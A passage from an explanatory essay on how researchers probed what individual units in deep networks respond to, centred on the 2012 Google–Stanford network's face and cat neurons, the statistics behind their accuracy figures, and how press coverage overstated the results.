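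The group also applied the method to units with random weights, whose optimal images can look like gratings too. The directions these units tolerated most were often messy and matched no recognizable change, so the method can reveal a difference between random and trained units that isn't visible in their optimal images. However, the comparison relies on animations of selected units, without a count of how many behaved this way or a significance test like Berkes and Wiskott's.

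It is also unclear how much the learned invariances helped recognition. Le and colleagues tested their networks on NORB, a dataset of objects photographed from many angles. Without fine-tuning on labels, the version they selected was an ordinary convolutional network (k = 1), which reached 94.5% accuracy. It had 48 maps, far more than the tiled networks in that comparison. After fine-tuning, a tiled network with k = 2 and 16 maps reached 96.1%.

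### Where the local view fails

Berkes and Wiskott point out that their definition of invariance applies only close to the optimal image. Stripes are a favorable case because a shifted grating is a mixture of just two images. For a small bright dot, the method can miss tolerance for shifts altogether. Take an image of five pixels in a row and an invented unit that returns the value of the brightest pixel:

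h(x) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅), with ‖x‖ = 1

The unit responds fully to a dot in any of the five positions. But near the optimal image (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), it responds exactly like a unit that depends only on the first pixel, and its second derivative is −1 in every direction. An animation toward the second pixel would stop at 37 degrees, where the response falls to 80% of its maximum. The response is 71% at 45 degrees but returns to 100% by 90 degrees, when the dot has moved to the second pixel. An invariance score based on shifted dots would easily detect this tolerance, and so might several gradient searches that ended on different pixels.

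The Montreal group wanted to follow such sets of images farther from the optimum. Erhan's talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* described work in progress on visualizing the "invariance manifold" of upper-layer units, the connected set of inputs over which a unit stays active. He hoped to use it to compare pretraining methods. In 2010, Technical Report 1355, by Erhan, Courville and Bengio, traced such sets for individual units.

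In principle, one can trace a set like this by searching for the strongest response at a fixed distance from the optimal image, then repeating the search at larger distances. The path can bend as the pattern changes, instead of staying on the great circle chosen at the peak. For the five-pixel unit, the strongest response would fall to 0.71 at 45 degrees and return to 1 at 90 degrees, where the search would find the dot's second position.

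*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) presents three inputs that each produce an activation of exactly 2.5 in the same third-layer unit of a network trained on faces. It infers that the unit responds to open eyes and a wide-open mouth and ignores features such as eyebrows. Equal activations alone are not evidence of a meaningful invariance, because Berkes and Wiskott's argument implies that almost every image has countless others that produce the same response. So the inference depends on what the three faces have in common, and three is a small number for deciding which features a unit ignores.

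### The objection of Zeiler and Fergus

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus objected in 2013 that activation maximization needs careful initialization and gives no information about a unit's invariances. The second objection is correct for a single optimal image, as units A and B show. Second derivatives provide information about invariances near the optimum, and traced sets can provide it farther away. Invariance scores measure a unit's invariance to whatever changes researchers test.

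The complaint about initialization is harder to answer. Berkes and Wiskott avoid the problem for quadratic units because their method reduces the search for the optimal image to finding one number in a known interval, so it needs no random starting image. The Stanford extension to other networks relies on a numerical search, so a poor starting point can lead to a minor peak. The second derivatives then describe the unit's behavior around that peak. Goodfellow and colleagues' test needs no gradient search because it starts from the gratings or film patches that excite the unit most, but it can miss a preferred pattern that is not among those tested.

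## The 2012 Google–Stanford network and its face neuron

In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Quoc Le, had suspected that category-selective units were out of reach. Three years later, such units appeared in a network that Le built with Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and four others at Google and Stanford. Their paper, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, tested whether a network could learn a face detector from images that nobody had labeled, cropped or sorted. Its best-known result was the face neuron, a unit near the top of the network that responded more strongly to faces than to other images. In 2022, the paper received an honorable mention for the *Test of Time Award* at ICML, the machine learning conference where Le had presented it.

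### Filtering, pooling and normalization

The network is a sparse autoencoder with three stages, and each stage repeats the same three layers:

1. **Filtering.** Each unit looks at an 18 × 18 window of its input, multiplies the values by its own weights and adds up the products. There is no sigmoid.
2. **Pooling.** Each unit takes a 5 × 5 neighborhood of filtering units, squares their outputs, adds the squares and takes the square root. This is L2 pooling.
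3. **Local contrast normalization.** Each unit takes one pooled value, subtracts a weighted average of the values around it, and divides the result by the typical size of such differences nearby.

The input is a 200 × 200 pixel color image with three channels, so each filtering unit in the first stage has 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 weights. Each stage produces eight maps, so each filtering unit in the second and third stages has 18 × 18 × 8 = 2,592 weights.

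Unlike Stanford's convolutional deep belief net, this network has separate weights for every position. It has 1.15 billion weights in total, according to Le's slides. This matches the layer sizes if windows move one pixel at a time and never extend past the edge of their input, which gives the three filtering layers about 260, 518 and 367 million weights. On the same assumptions, the network has about 1.7 million units, and each of the 125,000 units in the top layer depends on a 76 × 76 pixel area of the image. Google said in 2012 that most earlier networks had used 1 to 10 million connections.

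Separate weights let neighboring units learn different filters, as in the tiled networks of 2010, so pooling can provide tolerance for changes other than shifts. Le (2012), in *Tera-scale deep learning*, explains the mechanism with two filters that detect the same edge at different locations. If the edge is at the first location, the filters return 1 and 0, and the pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1. If the edge is at the second location, they return 0 and 1, and the pooled value is again 1. The pooled value would mean little if the two filters detected unrelated patterns, and the pooling layer has no weights to learn, so training must place related filters next to one another.

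Normalization makes the output depend on how a pattern differs from its surroundings. A pooled value of 12 among values near 10 gives the same result as 120 among values near 100, if the typical differences are also ten times as large. A value below its surroundings becomes negative. Doubling every pixel hardly affects the network's output, because the filtering and pooling results also double and normalization then divides out the factor of two.

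### What the training minimized

Each stage learns its filters by minimizing

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

Here xᵢ is a training image, or the output of the previous stage for that image. W₁ contains the filters, and W₂ contains the weights that turn the filter outputs back into an image. Hⱼ selects the squared filter outputs that pooling unit j combines. The small constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

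The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small only if the filter outputs preserve enough information to restore the input. The second term adds up the pooled activity. If two filters both return 1 for an image, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, when they belong to the same pool and 1 + 1 = 2 when they belong to separate pools. Training therefore favors few active pools per image and pools whose filters tend to be active together.

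This also explains why related edge detectors end up in the same pool. Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, consider two Gabor filters at the same angle whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. The two tend to respond strongly or weakly to the same images, because a strong edge at that angle excites at least one of them and usually both. A filter at a different angle varies more independently, so pooling it with them saves less.

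The penalty alone would be smallest if every filter were zero. Topographic independent component analysis, an older method with the same kind of pooling, avoided this by requiring the filters to be at right angles. Le replaced that strict requirement with the reconstruction term, which made training easier. The formula still has a flaw, because halving W₁ and doubling W₂ roughly halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, rebuilt the network on cheaper hardware and corrected the flaw by fixing the norm of every filter at 1 and using the same weights for encoding and decoding.

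Le and colleagues trained the three stages jointly by minimizing the sum of their objectives, whereas deep belief nets are trained greedily, one layer at a time. Joint training may not have mattered much. Coates and colleagues trained their network greedily, and when they tried joint training, it lowered the objective but didn't produce better object detectors.

### Ten million frames on a thousand machines

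The training set contained one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, to avoid near-duplicates. To estimate how common faces were, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) ran a standard face detector on 100,000 random patches of 60 × 60 pixels and found faces in fewer than 3% of them. They show thirty random training images in the appendix and point out that the faces vary in position, size and orientation. These frames were a much harder test of learning without labels than the Caltech-101 photographs used in 2009.

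People still choose where to point a camera, and they often put faces upright and near the middle. Coates and colleagues tested whether face-selective features could emerge without such framing, using 57 million patches of 32 × 32 pixels cropped from YouTube thumbnails at random positions and scales. They estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of the patches contained a well-framed face. They used a much simpler algorithm based on clustering, but a handful of its 150,000 second-layer features became good face detectors. They concluded that framing was not the source of the selectivity, though their result shows only that face-selective features can emerge without good framing. The 2012 network was trained on whole video frames, and the way people framed faces in them could still have made its task easier.

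Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, or about 1.15 million core-hours. Le's slides from the same year list the training time as a week, and one set lists 2,000 machines.

The software, called DistBelief, divided the work in two ways. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, describe it as a framework for clusters of thousands of machines. First, it split each copy of the network across 169 machines. Every machine stored the weights attached to one part of the image, and because each unit had only a small window, machines mostly needed data from others responsible for nearby parts. Second, it ran five copies of the network at once, each on its own fifth of the images. Each copy repeated the following steps:

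1. Fetch the current weights from a group of central machines, the parameter servers.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective on a small batch of images.
3. Send the gradient to the parameter servers, which update the weights immediately.

The copies updated the weights asynchronously, without waiting for one another. One copy might change the weights while another was still computing its gradient, so that gradient would be slightly out of date when it arrived. But a slow or broken machine did not hold up the rest.

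### Finding the face neuron

The trained network's units had no labels, so Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images to find out which unit, if any, detected faces. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of people, and the other 23,974 were random images from ImageNet, a large database of labeled photographs. They resized the images to fit the window of a top-layer unit.

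They then tested every unit as a face detector. For each unit, they found its lowest and highest activation on the test images and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between them. At each threshold, they classified images that produced a higher activation as faces and the rest as non-faces. The unit's score was its accuracy at the best threshold, and the face neuron was the unit with the highest score.

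The same procedure supplied several controls:

| What was tested | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% |
| Best unit after removing images with detected faces from training | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit without contrast normalization | 78.5% |
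| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

Le and colleagues concluded that a network can learn a face detector without any image being labeled as containing a face. They found units for cat faces and human bodies in the same way.

An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,770 errors, roughly half the 13,026 that would result from always answering "no". Many different mixes of missed faces and false alarms could produce this accuracy. For example, a unit would score 81.7% if it found 60% of the faces and wrongly accepted 6.5% of the other images, or if it found 85% of the faces and wrongly accepted 20% of the other images.

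The difference matters because faces are far rarer in ordinary images than in the test set. Suppose 3% of patches contain a face, and the second unit makes false alarms on the remaining patches at the same 20% rate. Only about one in nine patches above its threshold would then contain a face, compared with a little over one in five for the first unit. A higher threshold would improve both figures but miss more faces. The face neuron was therefore a useful signal for faces, but a poor face detector for ordinary video when used by itself.

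Le and colleagues also published histograms of the unit's activations. Values tended to be above zero for faces and below zero for other images, with some overlap. They took this difference as a sign that the network had learned to detect faces.

### What the controls say about training

The network with random weights is the most informative control for the effect of training. It had the same architecture, the same number of units to choose from and the same 20 thresholds, but its best unit reached only 67.0%, so training added 14.7 points to the best score.

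Le and colleagues trained the network again after deleting every training image in which an automatic detector found a face. The best unit then reached 72.5%, so 5.5 points of the 14.7-point gain remained and 9.2 disappeared. General features such as edges and rounded shapes probably account for much of what remained, though the detector must have missed some faces. The deleted images also contained bodies, hair and indoor scenes, so part of the 9.2-point drop may come from losing those rather than faces.

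Le and colleagues used linear filters to test whether the task needed a deep network. Each filter was a random patch of the training data, the size of a test image. They measured how closely every test image matched the patch, using the angle between the two as vectors, and again tried 20 thresholds. The best of the 100,000 patches reached 74.0%. This single template did better than the best first-layer unit, whose small window cannot contain a whole face, but scored 7.7 points below the face neuron.

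A linear filter trained on labeled faces could do better than random patches, but Le and colleagues did not report one. Coates and colleagues made that comparison in their own system by training a linear support vector machine on half of their labeled images. It reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 77%. Their best unsupervised feature reached 86%, so in their system the deeper feature beat a linear filter even though only the filter was trained with labels. The best feature learned directly from whole 32 × 32 patches reached only 64%.

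Other unsupervised methods did worse than the 2012 network on the same faces. Deep autoencoders reached 72.3% with three layers and 70.9% with six, and K-means, a clustering method, reached 72.5%. Le and colleagues gave these methods the same 1,000 machines for three days and tuned their settings. The K-means comparison was still uneven because they shrank its images to 40 × 40 pixels to save computation.

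Without contrast normalization, the best score fell from 81.7% to 78.5%. Accuracy on faces changed only slightly when Le and colleagues varied the filter width from 12 to 20 pixels and the number of maps from 6 to 10, so the result is unlikely to have depended on a lucky choice of those two settings.

### Could the best unit have been a lucky one?

Le and colleagues used the same 37,000 images to choose the unit, choose its threshold and report its accuracy. Researchers usually make such choices on one set of images and measure accuracy on another. Among more than a million units, some useless ones will score above average by luck, and choosing the unit with the highest score favors them.

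The number of test images limits how much luck can add. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.648 and n = 37,000, the standard error is 0.0025, or about 0.25 percentage points. The highest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.9 standard errors above the mean. If a million useless units had scores scattered around 64.8%, the highest score would be about 4.9 × 0.25 = 1.2 points above that, or 66.0%. Counting all 20 thresholds as separate attempts raises the gain only to about 1.4 points. The face neuron scored 16.9 points higher than always answering "no".

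Even 1.2 points is an overestimate. To score higher than a constant "no", a unit has to label some images as faces, and if its output is unrelated to faces, nearly two thirds of those labels will be wrong. Labeling 80 random images as faces would lose a net 24 or so correct answers on average, and a unit would need luck to recover them before it gained anything. After this loss, the best of 20 million attempts would gain only a little over 20 images, or 0.06 points. The 2013 replication by Coates and colleagues fits this estimate. The best unit they found in a network with random weights reached 64.8%, compared with 64.7% for guessing.

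These calculations treat the test images as independent, but several photographs of the same person carry less information than the same number of photographs of different people. If the 37,000 images carried only as much information as a quarter of that number of independent images, the standard error would double. The first estimate would then rise from 1.2 to 2.4 points, which is still a small part of the difference.

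Luck also cannot explain the 67.0% for random weights in the 2012 network. Some of its units must have responded differently to faces and other images before any training. Baek, Song and colleagues report in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) that face-selective units emerge reliably in randomly initialized networks, and that an untrained network can use them to detect faces. The random-weights score thus includes both the benefit of choosing the best unit and whatever the architecture contributes without training. Subtracting it from the trained network's 81.7% removes both and leaves 14.7 points.

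Coates and colleagues provided a further check by training a new network from scratch, since a fluke in one network's units would not carry over to another. Their network had 1.8 billion weights and was trained on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, using three machines with graphics processors. They tested it on 13,152 faces and 48,000 other images, reweighted to match the 2012 proportions, and their best unit reached 88.2%. A larger network with 11.2 billion weights did slightly worse, at 86.5%, so size alone did not produce better face units. The replication was not fully independent, since Ng took part in both projects and Le helped with the second. The researchers also chose the best unit on the test images again. Even so, finding another strong face unit makes it very unlikely that the 2012 result was luck.

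All the faces came from one collection and all the other images from another, which is a harder problem than luck. The collections may differ in framing, background or image quality, and a unit could tell them apart by responding to any of these differences. Setting aside half of the images for a final test would not have helped, because both halves would contain the same differences. The replication used the same two collections, so it has the same weakness. A better test would have taken faces and other images from the same source, such as YouTube frames outside the training set. Random ImageNet photographs can also contain people, and counting a response to their faces as an error would understate the unit's accuracy.

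Training used no labels, but the procedure also needed thousands of labeled faces to identify the face neuron. Coates and colleagues likewise describe using labels after training to examine what their network had learned. The score is for the best unit alone, so it doesn't show whether the 2012 network had one good face unit or thousands. In the clustering system, only a handful of the 150,000 features were good at detecting faces.

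### The top images and the optimal image

Le and colleagues used two visualizations to check that the unit responded to faces. The first showed the 48 test images that activated it most, all of them faces. Faces make up 35% of the test set, so 48 images drawn at random would all be faces less than once in 10²¹ draws.

But the top images came from the same test set that Le and colleagues used to choose the unit. A unit chosen for its high values on faces will usually have faces among its top images, so the grid is weaker evidence than it seems. The grid also shows only the highest values, since its 48 images amount to less than 0.4% of the faces in the set, and the overlap between faces and other images occurs at much lower values.

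Looking at the top images from the unlabeled training data is a stronger test, because faces are rare there. Coates and colleagues did this for a feature that pooled several face-selective ones. They show some of the patches that strongly activated it. Virtually all of these are faces, in various positions and sizes, even though well-framed faces made up far fewer than one in a thousand patches in the data.

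For the second picture, Le and colleagues used activation maximization with the norm of the image fixed at 1. They used projected gradient ascent with a line search, which differs from the Montreal procedure mainly in how it sets the step size. At each step, the program tries different distances along the gradient and picks one that raises the activation, rather than using a fixed step size.

The choice of norm matters less here than it did for Montreal's sigmoid networks, because normalization removes the image's overall strength. The best pattern at norm 1 is also the best at norm 10, unless the image is so faint that the normalization stops dividing by the local contrast.

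The result was a blurred but recognizable face with eyes, a nose and a mouth. Le and colleagues concluded from the two pictures that the unit had learned the concept of faces. The optimal image is the better evidence because the search computes it from the weights without using test images. If the unit had distinguished the two collections mainly by their backgrounds or image quality, the search would probably not have produced facial features. Coates and colleagues applied the same procedure to the best units of their own network and obtained similar pictures.

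The picture shows only that the unit responds more strongly to a face than to other patterns of equal strength. It does not show how much weaker the response is to a round clock or a dog's head, which may share much of the pattern. The unit's 81.7% accuracy suggests that many images without faces also activate it, or that many faces do not.

### Ten faces, shifted, scaled and turned

To test invariance, Le and colleagues took ten face images, shifted and rescaled them, and plotted the face neuron's average response to each version. For rotation, they used ten sequences from the Sheffield Face Database, each showing one person's head turning in depth. These photographs were black and white, but the network processed them as color images. The plots in Le's slides cover horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 20 pixels, sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and turns of up to 90 degrees.

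Le and colleagues concluded that the unit was robust to all three kinds of change, and stressed that scaling and rotation in depth are especially difficult. Rotation in depth hides some parts of the face and reveals others, so simply rearranging pixels cannot reproduce it. Goodfellow and colleagues had found in 2009 that units in their networks tolerated such rotation poorly, so a face unit that tolerated it after training on unlabeled frames was a clear advance.

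Ten faces are a small sample, however, and an average can hide large differences between them. The average response would fall by 20% if the neuron responded 20% less to every face, but also if it stopped responding to two faces and responded fully to the other eight. The curves also do not show how many of the altered faces stayed above the threshold that counted as "face". The 2009 invariance score, which Le had helped to design, measures this, and applying it to several hundred faces would have quantified the claim.

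The size of the shifts suggests that the tolerance was partly learned. If pooling windows moved one pixel at a time, each of the three pooling layers could tolerate a shift of about two pixels in either direction, for a total of about six. A 20-pixel shift is more than three times that and about a quarter of the unit's estimated 76-pixel window. Because the network does not share weights, even the small tolerance from pooling depends on training to place suitable filters next to one another. The same curves for a network with random weights would have shown how much of the tolerance came from learning, and curves for the network trained without detected faces would have shown how much of it required faces in the training data.

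## The cat neuron and what was said about it

The face neuron was the main result of the 2012 paper, but newspapers mostly wrote about a unit in the same network that responded to cat faces. This unit was less accurate than the face neuron. It became famous because of a blurred picture and what Google's researchers told the press in June 2012.

### A search with labeled cats

In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le and colleagues explain that they tested for cats and human bodies because both are common on YouTube. They picked the categories first, rather than noticing an interesting unit and then working out what it detected. They then gathered images that people had already labeled and searched the trained network for the unit that best distinguished each category from other images.

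For the cat test, they took 10,000 cat faces from a dataset for detecting cat heads and added 18,409 random images from ImageNet. Cats made up 35.2% of the images, the same share as faces in the earlier test, so always answering "no" was again 64.8% accurate. For the body test, they took 13,026 images with people and 23,974 without from a pedestrian detection benchmark. As before, they tried 20 thresholds per unit and reported the best unit at its best threshold.

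| Detector | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best first-layer unit | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Better of two deep autoencoders | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| K-means | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Best unit without contrast normalization | 69.3% | 71.8% |
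| Best unit in the full network | 74.8% | 76.7% |

The paper has two values for some of these results. The cat unit's accuracy is 74.8% in the text and in one half of the results table, but 74.6% in the other half. The best linear filter's accuracy for cats is 67.8% in the table and 67.2% in the text. The 0.2-point difference amounts to 57 of the 28,409 images, so none of the conclusions depend on it.

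Training added 8.8 points for cats and 10.2 for bodies, compared with 14.7 for faces. Faces were also easier to recognize with a simple template. The best one, a single random patch, reached 74.0% on faces but only 67.8% on cats. The trained units beat the best template for each category by similar margins, 7.0 points for cats, 7.7 for faces and 8.6 for bodies. The cat unit's lower score may therefore be due more to a harder test than to a worse unit. By the estimate used for the face neuron, luck in choosing the best unit could add at most about 1.4 points.

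The other two tests had a weakness, because their positive and negative images came from different collections. In the body test, all the images came from the same benchmark, and training still added about ten points. But the category was narrower than its name implies, because the people in a pedestrian benchmark are mostly upright.

Le and colleagues tested the cat unit less thoroughly than the face neuron. For the face neuron, they retrained the network without the frames in which a program detected human faces. They report no such experiment for cats, so it is unclear how much of the 8.8 points depended on cats in the training videos. They also report invariance tests only for the face neuron, although they write in their conclusion that all three units are invariant to changes of scale and rotation in depth.

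### What an accuracy of 74.8% means

Le and colleagues do not report the unit's hit rate, the share of cats it caught, or its false-alarm rate, the share of other images it took for cats. The accuracy still limits what these could have been. It corresponds to about 21,250 correct answers, 2,841 more than always answering "no" would give. Compared with that baseline, every cat the unit catches adds a correct answer and every false alarm removes one, so

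false alarms = cats caught − 2,841

The unit must therefore have detected at least 28% of the cats. If it detected half of them, it also wrongly flagged about 12% of the images without cats (about 2,160 images), and about 70% of the images it flagged contained cats.

That figure would be much lower on images where cats are rare. Suppose one image in a hundred shows a cat. Among 10,000 images, the unit would catch 50 of the 100 cats and raise about 1,160 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only about 4% of its alarms would be right. Other hit rates that fit the same accuracy give these results:

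| Cats caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right in the test set | Alarms that are right if 1 image in 100 shows a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 12% | 70% | 4% |
| 70% | 23% | 63% | 3% |
| 90% | 33% | 59% | 3% |

It is reasonable to guess that the unit catches about half the cats. If the activations for cats and for other images follow normal curves of equal width, the best threshold for this test catches about 53% of the cats and wrongly flags about 13% of the other images. A random cat face would then excite the unit more than a random other image about 80% of the time.

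Even if only 4% of alarms are right, an image that triggers one is four times as likely to show a cat as an image picked at random. The threshold that works best when a third of the images show cats is too low for a collection where cats are rare. Under the same assumption about normal curves, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 13% of the cats, and about one alarm in nine would be right. By itself, the unit would be a poor tool for finding cats on YouTube, but its response is clearly related to cat faces.

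### How the researchers made the picture

The famous picture is the cat unit's optimal image. Le and colleagues identified the unit with the labeled test, then computed the picture as they had for the face neuron. Here too, the picture supports the test result because the search used only the network's weights and no test images.

The search adjusted pixels to raise the activation of one unit, but popular accounts often described this process incorrectly. X's *Brain*, a web page by the Google research lab where the project began, describes the image as an assembly of all the features that make up a cat, based on the millions of images the network received. The search did not collect features from those images. Kevin Kelly correctly wrote on his blog The Technium that the picture probably did not exist anywhere on the internet. He also wrote that it showed what the network "thinks" it "saw",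 but the network never produces such a picture when it processes a video frame. The researchers generated the picture for one unit, and another unit would have given a different picture.

In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine article, Lewis-Kraus (2016) compares the visualization to an MRI scan. He writes that the researchers learned from it that a ghostly cat face made the artificial neurons "vote" with the greatest collective enthusiasm. However, the picture maximizes the response of one unit, not the combined response of many. The researchers had also already used labeled photographs to find that unit before they made the visualization.

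### What Google and the press said

The training objective did not favor cats over any other regularity in the 10 million images from YouTube, and the researchers looked for cats after training had ended. The New York Times first reported the story on June 25, 2012. *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (Markoff, 2012) said that "Google's brain", given those images, "looked for cats".

Google published its own account the next day. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) informally describe the experiment as showing YouTube videos to a very small "newborn brain" for a week to see what it would learn. They had expected it to learn to recognize common objects. They report that one artificial neuron "learned to detect cats" and, more cautiously, that it learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats. The second description fits the measurements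 better. Readers would expect a cat detector to find most cats with few false alarms, and the published accuracy does not establish that the neuron did so.

The most quoted remark came from Jeff Dean, who told Markoff, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." He also said, "We never told it during the training, 'This is a cat.'" The second statement is accurate because it is limited to training; the researchers used labels afterward, when they searched for the unit. The first claims much more. The test used only cat faces, but most people's concept of a cat also covers a cat seen from behind, a sleeping cat and the difference between a cat and a small dog. Dean acknowledged part of this when he added that the network probably had other units for side views of cats. If so, the cat neuron held only part of what the network had learned about cats.

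Dean's wording was close to the paper's. Le and colleagues write that their results confirm that the network learns "the concepts of cat faces and human bodies", though in the abstract they say only that it is "sensitive to" such concepts. Objections to the word "concept" therefore apply to the paper as well as the press coverage.

Markoff also reported that the simulation had outperformed all earlier efforts by "roughly doubling" the accuracy of recognizing objects from a list of 20,000. In the paper, accuracy on ImageNet's roughly 22,000 categories rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. This is a relative gain of 70%, the figure Dean and Ng used, and is less than a doubling. On an older version of the task with about 10,000 categories, the gain over the best earlier result was only 15%. The article also made it easy to confuse this result with the cat unit, but ImageNet accuracy was a separate test.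 For that test, Le and colleagues took a network that had learned from both YouTube and ImageNet images and trained it further on labeled photographs.

Slate's *In Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough, Google Computers Teach Themselves To Spot Cats* (2012) says that the network recognized faces with 82% accuracy after unsupervised learning followed by supervised training. This understates the result, because the face neuron reached 81.7% without training on labels. Slate also gives the network's accuracy on a broad range of features as 16.7%. In the paper, that figure is other researchers' earlier record on the 10,000-category task.

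The mistake on X's page is more serious. The frames used to train the network were random, but according to X, the team fed it thumbnails "of cats" from 10 million YouTube videos. If every frame had shown a cat, the experiment would have had the same problem as Stanford's single-category networks of 2009.

DV Hardware's *Google artificial brain project learns to recognize cats* lists accuracies of 81.7% for faces, 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats. A program that never finds a cat would score 64.8% on the same test. Without that baseline, readers could mistake the 74.8%, which is correct as an accuracy, for the share of cats found.

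### What the other units responded to

Press coverage could also give the impression that cats were especially important to the network. According to Slate, Google's computers quickly concluded that cats' faces were among the more important features to recognize on YouTube. The blog Why Evolution Is True (2012) joked that the network had come up with cat recognition and "NOT squid recognition". Le and colleagues report tests for faces, cat faces and bodies, but none for squid or anything else that might have served as a comparison. Their results show that the network had a unit for cat faces, but not that cats were more important to it than hundreds of other things in the videos.

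Some units responded to patterns that people have no word for. Dean told Slate that the network had learned many concepts with little meaning to humans, such as "tool-like objects oriented at 30 degrees", which included spatulas and needle-nose pliers. Lewis-Kraus mentions another pattern that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat. Both examples are anecdotes, with no test set or accuracy figure. They suggest that the cat unit was not typical, since the researchers chose it because it matched a familiar category. The three tests each report only the best unit, so they don't show how many of the other units match a familiar category.

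### The researchers' own cautions

The researchers compared their network with the brain more cautiously than much of the coverage did. They call the idea of highly specific "grandmother neurons" a conjecture and say that neuroscientists are still investigating how specific real neurons are. From their own result, they draw only the informal conclusion that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces together by seeing many of them, without guidance or rewards. Showing that babies do learn this way would require studies of infants.

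X goes much further, claiming the project showed that neural networks mirror a key theory of how the brain works. But Ng told Markoff in 2012 that comparing the network's numerical parameters to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". Le and colleagues also point out that the human visual cortex has a million times as many neurons and synapses as their network.

Ng also doubted that size alone would be enough. It would be fantastic, he said, if researchers only had to run existing algorithms on a larger scale, but "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". Dean, by contrast, told Slate the main lesson was that more processing power and more data make a difference, and that both would keep growing.

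A Google employee went even further in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the week of the conference, writing that the paper had convinced him that raw computation was now the main limit on machine learning. He also admitted that training such networks still owed "a lot to black magic", and that some networks with near-record scores on handwritten digits failed to learn the same digits with the colors inverted.

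The 2013 replication by Coates and colleagues partly supports Ng, since their larger network had no better face unit than their smaller one. But the comparison covered only one algorithm and one kind of object, so it is weak evidence of how networks in general improve with size.

### Skeptics in 2012 and later

Some of the earliest objections came from anonymous readers of Why Evolution Is True, which covered the story on July 7, 2012. One wrote that 15.8% accuracy "means 'doesn't work at all' in my dictionary". Another replied that the mammalian brain is very complicated and that the best supercomputers could simulate only a small part of it. A better reply is that the task was extremely hard. With 22,000 categories, random guessing is right less than 0.005% of the time, so 15.8% is more than 3,000 times better than chance. In June, Educating Silicon had already noted that the system "still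 fails 85% of the time" on a very hard test, but called it big progress. The objection applies only to the ImageNet result and has no bearing on whether the network had a cat unit.

A second reader warned against "the Google Hype" because unsupervised neural networks had existed for decades. He cited the network Teuvo Kohonen published in 1982, and added that many statistical methods could achieve the same ends more efficiently. He was right about the history, and his complaint is fair when applied to coverage that made learning without labels sound new. Markoff had told his readers that some of the ideas were old and that the scale was new. Le and colleagues cite several earlier unsupervised methods, but claim that most of these had learned only simple features such as edges and blobs.

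The paper contains some evidence against the objection about efficiency. K-means, an older and simpler statistical method, scored 6.3 points below the cat unit with the same computing resources. Even allowing for the smaller images K-means worked on, this result makes it unlikely that any standard method of the time would have produced an equally good cat unit with less effort.

The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a broader objection in The New Yorker on November 25, 2012, after the Times had run a front-page story on deep learning. He argued that deep learning was only one part of building intelligent machines and that it lacked ways to represent causes or draw logical inferences. He repeated these remarks in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) and called for combining deep learning with symbol manipulation. His argument is consistent with all the measurements in the cat paper.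 Even if the unit had been 100% accurate on cat faces, the network would have had no way to infer that a cat that has gone behind a sofa is still there.

Marcus's argument does apply to Dean's remark about inventing a concept. No unit that responds to patterns of pixels has the concept of a cat if having it includes knowing that cats are animals, that kittens grow into cats and that a toy cat is not alive. The unit did have the concept to a limited degree if that only means grouping cat faces separately from other images. The 74.8% measures how well it did this grouping, which is a much simpler task.

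In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, published in The New Yorker in January 2014, Marcus also complained about a series of enthusiastic stories in the Times. Markoff, who had written the cat story, had just written another about "brainlike computers" that learn from experience. Marcus's complaint was only partly fair to the cat story. That story opened with "a simulation of the human brain", exaggerated the gain on ImageNet and said that the software appeared to closely mirror biological theories. But it also quoted Ng at length on his doubts about the brain analogy and the algorithm, near the end, where fewer readers would have seen them.

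### How the story changed

By 2016, the work was known as "the cat paper". Lewis-Kraus credited it with making Google Brain famous and wrote that the network had "seized the idea for itself". He thought it had shown that machines could learn from unlabeled data, perhaps even data about things people had not yet recognized. The published tests could not show that machines could learn about unrecognized things, because Le and colleagues needed thousands of labeled examples of a category people already recognized to find each unit.

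Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, gives a different 2012 paper as an example of the work that revived the field, the one on ImageNet by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Their network learned from labeled photographs, whereas the Google–Stanford result was notable because its network learned without labels.

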